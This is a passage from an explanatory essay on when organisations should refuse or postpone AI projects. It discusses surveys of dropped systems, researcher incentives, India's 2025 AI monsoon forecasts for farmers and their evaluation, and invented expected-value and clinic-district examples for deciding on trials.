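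The 85% figure probably overstates how often organisations wait until after launch to drop a system. Journalists and campaigners seldom hear about systems that never launched, so these rarely get into an incident database. The figure does show that the dropped systems the public learns about have usually already been in use.

To find less public cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI. Respondents reported 12 systems that their organisations had dropped, most of them before launch, and five that continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. The reasons differed from those in the database. Practical difficulties with development, such as poor data or weak performance, played a part in 14 of these 17 cases, and ethical concerns in only three. Most respondents described no formal process for deciding whether to build.

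One of the five continued systems was meant to detect disease outbreaks. Another extracted details from property leases. The respondent had warned that the software might invent information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

A survey of 28 people recruited through professional networks can't show how common such cases are. The respondents may also have been wrong about the five systems, and their organisations had no chance to reply. But the missing process matters even if only some organisations lack one, because staff there have nobody whose job is to hear their doubts.

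One database case resembles Sierra Leone's placement of teachers. Italy dropped an algorithm for moving teachers between schools, which auditors called "a bombastic, redundant and non-maintenance-oriented system". Its builders lacked the expertise to do the job well, so nobody could evaluate the system properly. Filling in the staff row of a table like the one above could have exposed the lack of expertise.

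Several survey respondents said their organisations would probably retry dropped projects if they had more time or staff. One team that had tried to identify fishing operations at high risk of labour abuse would return to the idea if it had a close partnership with front-line organisations. Chappidi and Singh recommend writing down the conditions for reopening a project.

### Why refusing is hard

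Refusing a project has immediate drawbacks for the people involved. A programme officer may have to return unspent money, a minister may lose an announcement, and a supplier loses a sale, while the people spared a bad system will probably never know. In earlier research that Chappidi and Singh cite, pressure from outside organisations strongly influenced decisions about AI in US public agencies. Agencies that depend on donors for much of their budget are likely to feel more of this pressure.

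Researchers have their own reasons to continue with an AI project. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers, mostly at universities in rich countries, discussed AI projects for poor or neglected communities. Their careers depend on publishing new methods, and months of engineering work in the field may not lead to a paper. One described adding unnecessary technical improvements to get field projects published. A printed checklist that solved the problem would be even harder to publish, so researchers have little professional incentive to recommend one.

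The same paper cites a study in which 72% of such projects never left research and development. Some may have ended because a student graduated or a grant ran out, without anyone deciding that the project was a bad idea, so the figure doesn't show that refusal is common. The number of projects rose from 170 to more than 600 between 2018 and 2023, so a record of why the earlier ones stopped would save later teams a lot of work.

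A funder can make it easier to decline a project by paying for the checks separately from the system. For example, it could give a district $15,000 to work through the table and count any of the four answers as a success. The district would then have less reason to hide a bad finding, and the funder would risk much less than the cost of a launch.

### What refusing can cost

Officials can also be too quick to refuse. If a system harms someone, the press may blame the minister who approved it, but nobody is likely to blame a minister for an illness that a rejected system would have caught. People with no doctor nearby may be choosing between an imperfect tool and a neighbour's advice, so comparing the tool with a good clinic would be misleading.

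India's monsoon forecasts are a strong example of AI that reaches many people cheaply. A farmer who sows after the first heavy rain can lose the seed if a dry spell follows. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent text messages to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, telling them how likely lasting rain was to start in their area over the next four weeks.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the forecasters decided what was good enough to send. Their rule was to send a forecast only if it did better than what farmers already knew, which included roughly when the rains usually come and whether they had come yet. In one region, a forecast based only on past dates would put the chance of onset in the week after 26 June at 9%. If the rains haven't started by then, the chance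 is 42%. A forecast that beats only the 9% estimate is easy to make but of little use to a farmer who can see that the fields are dry.

The AI weather models failed this test on their own when forecasting more than a week ahead. The forecasters then combined Google's model and one from Europe's joint weather centre with a statistical model based on 124 years of Indian rainfall records. The combination beat the farmers' baseline up to four weeks ahead in tests on 2000 to 2024, and up to three weeks ahead in tests on 1965 to 1978. The team also limited the programme to areas that suited it, based partly on how well the AI models worked there. So before any farmer received a message, the forecasters had declined to use the AI models alone and had reduced the programme's scope.

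In 2025, the monsoon reached the Indian mainland eight days early, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, but in 7 of the 28 areas that received them, the rains had started, by the forecasters' definition, before the first message went out.

According to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), the weather forecast programme cost about $0.027 per farmer, or roughly $1 million in total. Farmers changed what they did in five of six randomised trials of weather forecasts, and four trials found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. The programme would have covered its cost if one recipient in 185 had gained $5, provided wrong forecasts did little damage.

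Those trials tested other forecasts, some combined with price information. In the trial that found no change, farmers received up to a hundred messages a month and may have overlooked the forecasts among them. The commission also has an interest in the programme. Its staff work at a University of Chicago laboratory that helped to run it, and the economist Michael Kremer, one of the forecasters, sits on the board of PxD, the non-profit that tested the messages.

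### What the forecasts' own evaluation found

The direct evidence on the 2025 programme is much weaker than the evidence on forecasts in general. Government call centres phoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, and 31% to 52% said they had adjusted their planting decisions, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The survey had no comparison group, even though farmers adjust their plans every year, and some may have told the government caller what they thought the caller wanted to hear.

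The programme's randomised study took place in the state of Odisha. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a survey of 2,058 farmers in 118 administrative areas. In 57 randomly chosen areas, the state government added recorded voice calls to the text messages. Farmers in the other areas received only the texts. The study therefore tests what the calls add, as Harigaya (2025) explains in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*. If the texts already worked well, the calls might make no difference, and the study would find no effect even though the programme was useful.

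The researchers moved the study's end date from December 2025 to June 2026 (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) and do not seem to have published the results yet. In August 2026, a minister told parliament that AI weather advisories had reached 52.8 million farmers and that the government had not specifically assessed AI's effect on farming (IndiAgri, *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact*, 2026).

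Aitken and colleagues argue that harvests would be a poor test anyway. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed because of a 30% risk of drought may harvest less if the rain is good, but the choice may still have been sensible. They propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions. This works only if farmers understand the forecast, so the wording matters. PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) describes tests in which farmers understood a probability better when it was written as "20%, meaning 20 in 100".

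Even if changed decisions are the right measure, measuring them still requires comparing farmers who got the message with farmers who didn't. J-PAL reports that researchers in an earlier trial in the state of Telangana kept 100 villages without forecasts for this purpose. The ministry could have done the same by randomly choosing a few areas to start a year later, although farmers there would have missed the warning about the pause.

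Sending the forecasts was probably still the right decision. Farmers lacked a specific piece of information that they could act on themselves. The ministry already had their phone numbers, and the government now pays for delivery, according to PxD. India's own weather agencies now produce AI forecasts for 16 states, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*, so the service no longer depends on a foreign university. If the messages stopped, farmers would rely on their own judgement, which they have kept using throughout.

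Few AI proposals have all these advantages. ICTworks contrasts this single message with broad farming apps that struggle to get beyond 50,000 users. Low cost per person can also hide a risk, because a mistake in a message to 38 million people reaches all of them at once. The forecasts suited that scale because the team had tested them against what farmers already knew, and because they gave probabilities, which left the decision to the farmer.

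### Putting numbers on the choice

Once a project has passed every row that could settle the decision alone, a deployer can compare the remaining options by their average value. In an invented example, an AI system has a 30% chance of success. Success would be worth $500,000 after costs, and failure would lose $200,000. A non-AI alternative would reliably be worth $60,000, and a trial would cost $30,000.

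| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.3 × $500,000 − 0.7 × $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Use the non-AI alternative | | $60,000 |
| Run a perfectly reliable trial, then choose | 0.3 × $500,000 + 0.7 × $60,000 − $30,000 | $162,000 |
| Run an imperfect trial, then choose | 0.24 × $500,000 − 0.07 × $200,000 + 0.69 × $60,000 − $30,000 | $117,400 |
| Run a trial, then deploy whatever it finds | $10,000 − $30,000 | −$20,000 |

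Deploying immediately is slightly better than doing nothing but much worse than the alternative. The trial is valuable because it lets the deployer switch to the alternative in the 70% of cases where the AI would fail. No real trial is perfectly reliable, so the fourth row shows the result for one that passes 80% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. Running such a trial first is still worth nearly twice as much as going straight to the alternative.

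In the last row, the ministry has already decided to deploy, so the trial can't change the decision and its whole cost is a loss.

The 30% chance of success is the weakest number in the example because the record of past projects is too poor to supply a reliable rate. With the other figures unchanged, a perfect trial is still the best choice if the chance of success is anywhere between about 7% and 88%. The deployer should use the alternative without a trial below that range and deploy AI straight away above it. Without a trial, AI beats the alternative only if its chance of success is above about 37%.

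Waiting also reduces the benefits. If they would last five years and the trial delays everything by one, each option loses about a fifth of its value. The perfect trial is then worth $123,600, still twice the value of the alternative. But in an epidemic, a year's delay might lose most of the benefit, so it could make sense to deploy while collecting evidence.

In an average value, a dollar lost by a poor family counts the same as a dollar saved by a ministry, so the limit on harm comes first. A project with an average value of $162,000 should still stop if its losses would fall on people who can't afford them.

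### A verdict for the imagined district

A donor has offered to put a language model in all 40 of a district's clinics and pay for the launch and first two years. The findings below are invented, except for the trial evidence from Penda's clinics in Kenya.

| Check | Finding | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Staff followed a specialist's advice in 120 of 200 visits, but clinics have no diabetes tests | Reduce: leave out diabetes |
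| Alternatives | Follow-up calls from nurses prevent treatment failures for $100 each | Weigh |
| Errors | No dangerous advice in 500 test cases, and a clinician makes every decision | Proceed, with monthly checks |
| Place | Only the 15 busiest clinics have a reliable connection | Reduce to 15 clinics |
| Staff | The district has one technician, not two | Reduce to 15 clinics |
| Upkeep | The district will budget $40,000 a year, but the full system costs $78,800 | Decline the full system |
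| Ending | Nobody has tried a week without the system | Postpone until after a drill |
| Trial | Penda's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but there may have been no benefit | Postpone until there is better evidence |

Upkeep alone is reason enough for the district to decline the full system. A version for the 15 busiest clinics costs $39,800 a year, just within the budget, and none of the four decisive rows rules it out. Testing found no dangerous answers in 500 cases, but the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 600 of the 100,000 visits a year in those clinics. Clinicians would catch some of these, and the monthly checks might find others.

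If the smaller launch costs $60,000, spread over five years, the system costs $51,800 a year. Spending the same money on nurse calls would prevent 518 treatment failures. The AI would prevent nearly as many, about 500 in 100,000 visits, if it works as well as Penda's best estimate. But that estimate is uncertain, so the calls are the safer choice for now.

The district should therefore postpone the smaller version and start the nurse calls now, if the donor agrees to pay for them. It can't afford a trial large enough to settle the question, but it can offer its 15 clinics to the ministry for a shared trial. A shared trial is worth doing because a tool that prevented ten failures per 1,000 visits would do almost twice as much as the calls for the same money, and models have improved since the Kenyan trial.

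If some clinics have no trained clinician on certain days, the shared trial should analyse their results separately, because less experienced staff might gain more from the tool but miss more of its mistakes. The calls are a poor alternative for patients nobody has examined, so those clinics may need a different decision.

The written decision could read: "Postponed for 12 months. We will proceed in 15 clinics if the shared trial finds at least six fewer treatment failures per 1,000 visits and staff cope in a week-long drill." Six is slightly more than the 5.2 needed to match the calls because the district would also take on the risk of depending on a supplier. The decision should name the official who will check both conditions. If no shared trial has started by the end of the year, the district should decline and keep paying for the calls.
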